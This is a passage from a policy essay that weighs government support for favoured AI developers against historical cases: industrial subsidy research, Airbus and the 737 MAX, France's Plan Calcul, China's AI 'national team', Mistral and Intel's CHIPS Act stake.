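Korea's lasting gains seem unusual. The International Monetary Fund article *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that subsidized companies keep investing more, but their gains in productivity and output fade quickly and can reverse after a few years. Products become more competitive mostly where they were already competitive, and the article does not find that support starts a self-reinforcing cycle of success.

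If AI is similar, a subsidised developer might own more chips for years without keeping its lead. That would weaken both the case for a head start and the fear that a temporary advantage will become a permanent monopoly. But AI may differ, because better models can speed up research on their successors in a way that better steel cannot.

AI also shares some features with industries where support has been followed by larger gains. Jakubik and colleagues find that the gains can be up to four times as large in industries with high profit margins and a heavy need for outside finance. SUERF's *Industrial Policies and Firm Performance* reports a similar pattern, and adds that support works better for industries that supply many others. AI developers rely heavily on investors, and many other companies build products on their models. A government could therefore probably increase a favoured developer's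 output, at least for a while.

Other governments may then respond with subsidies of their own. Jakubik and colleagues found that when one country subsidises a strategic industry, others often follow, and they warn of an expensive arms race that leaves all the countries involved worse off. The problem is the same as when a rival finds a new sponsor, except that here the sponsor is another state.

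Economists disagree more about how to decide when support should end than about whether it should end. *Industrial Policy for Development* (Fernandes and Reed, 2026), a World Bank report, warns that automatic end dates can stop a policy before companies have learned enough to benefit. The World Bank's summary of the report recommends extending support only for activities that have improved and could eventually compete. It also recommends that the agencies in charge be independent of politicians and interest groups.

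A review of this kind lacks the protection against monopoly that a fixed expiry date offers. A favoured AI developer could also pass every commercial test of improvement while becoming less careful about safety.

### Airbus

Airbus is the strongest example of governments creating a company that caught up with a dominant one. France and West Germany set it up in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, chiefly Boeing. Spain and Britain joined later. The governments lent Airbus money to develop each new aircraft, and Airbus repaid the loans from sales, so taxpayers bore much of the loss if an aircraft sold badly. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after it was founded.

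Judged by market share, the governments that backed Airbus chose well. They had few domestic rivals to discourage, because Airbus brought the main national manufacturers together. Airbus's weaker foreign rivals left the market. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the early 1980s, and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997. Both had other problems, so European subsidies were at most part of the reason. Boeing, the strongest rival, kept competing, as contest theory would predict for the rival with the most to win.

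European governments kept supporting Airbus after it had caught up with Boeing. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2004, and the European Union (EU) responded with a complaint about Boeing. The WTO's appeal judges found in 2011 that European subsidies had caused serious harm to American interests. In 2012 they reached a similar conclusion about American support for Boeing, which included government research money and state tax breaks. In 2018 the WTO still found fault with European loans for two newer Airbus aircraft. It later allowed the United States to retaliate against about $7.5 billion of trade a year, and the EU against about $4 billion. The two sides suspended their retaliatory tariffs only in 2021.

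The rivalry also affected safety. When Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in 2010, Boeing responded by putting new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Two of the resulting 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A US House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes named the pressure to compete with Airbus as one of the underlying problems.

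By then Airbus and Boeing were roughly equal, so the crashes are better evidence about close races than about subsidies. But they do show how a policy can achieve its goal of creating a strong European competitor while adding to the pressure on a rival to cut corners. A government that helped a careful AI developer catch up with a less careful leader would run the same risk.

### France's Plan Calcul

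France also tried to build a champion in computing. In 1964 the American company General Electric took control of Machines Bull, France's leading computer maker, and the US government restricted the sale of powerful computers to the French nuclear programme. President Charles de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul. It merged smaller French companies into a new one, CII, and supported CII with subsidies and government orders.

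CII never came close to IBM, which dominated the market. In 1973 it formed an alliance with Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands. The alliance collapsed in 1975 after a new French government decided to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, the successor to the company whose sale to the Americans had prompted the plan.

The government had removed domestic competition by merger, so it had no other large French computer maker to turn to when CII disappointed. Some of the most original work happened outside CII. In 1973 R2E, a small French company, introduced the Micral, one of the first microcomputers. The state had organised CII around large computers shortly before small ones began to transform the industry.

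The French state supported Bull long after the plan ended. It nationalised the company in 1982, rescued it repeatedly and privatised it in the 1990s. In 2025 the state agreed to buy Bull's successor, the advanced computing business of the French company Atos, because it considered the technology strategically important. A government that regards a capability as vital finds it hard to stop supporting the company that provides it, however badly the company has done.

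### China's AI "national team"

China has already chosen leaders in AI. In November 2017 its science ministry gave four companies responsibility for "open innovation platforms": Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for managing cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. It added SenseTime, a computer vision company, in 2018 and ten more companies, including Huawei, in 2019. Commentators called these companies the "national team".

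The title brought official recognition and a mandate to build tools that smaller companies could use. It probably also made it easier to win local government contracts and influence technical standards. It did not bring enough funding to decide who led the industry, and the companies were expected to pay for much of the work themselves. Each company also had its own field, which resembled the arrangement in the theory of Aghion and colleagues where capable companies avoid competing with each other and innovate less.

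The ministry's choices had mixed results. Alibaba later developed Qwen, one of the most widely used families of open models. But the list did not include DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that drew the most attention in 2025, because the company did not exist when the ministry made its choices. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, and in January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. The ministry had also organised the list around uses such as speech and vision, before general-purpose language models became the centre of the field.

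The list did not discourage DeepSeek, but this is only weak evidence against a discouragement effect, because the advantage was modest and a rich backer could ignore it. The case is better evidence of how quickly a choice can go out of date. President Xi Jinping included Liang in a meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February 2025, a month after R1 appeared, so the state recognised DeepSeek only after it had emerged as a winner.

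### Mistral and Intel

European governments have since begun supporting Mistral, an AI company founded in Paris in 2023. The French public investment bank Bpifrance owns shares in it, and French leaders have promoted it as an alternative to American developers. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving it access to Mistral's models.

Most of Mistral's money has come from private investors. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, of which the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML provided €1.3 billion. The round was worth about $2 billion, or 3 per cent of the lower estimate of what a one-year lead in compute would cost. State support has helped to keep a European developer competing, but it is far too small to make the leading American companies give up. It is too early to say whether France chose well or will know when to end its support.

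Intel once led the world in making advanced chips, then fell behind the Taiwanese company TSMC. The US government awarded Intel billions of dollars under the CHIPS Act of 2022, but it also supported TSMC, Samsung and Micron, so it initially backed several companies rather than a single champion.

In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10 per cent in return for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already awarded as grants. The government did not take a board seat, and it gave up its right to claw back, or share in profits from, $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. The following month Nvidia, which competes with Intel in some markets, agreed to invest $5 billion in the company.

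Intel's earlier grants had come with conditions like those a policy designer might attach to a head start. The government dropped some of them when Intel was struggling and no other American-owned company could make comparable processors. Those conditions concerned money, which officials can count. A government that depended on one AI developer would have at least as much reason to relax safety conditions, and the public would find that harder to detect.
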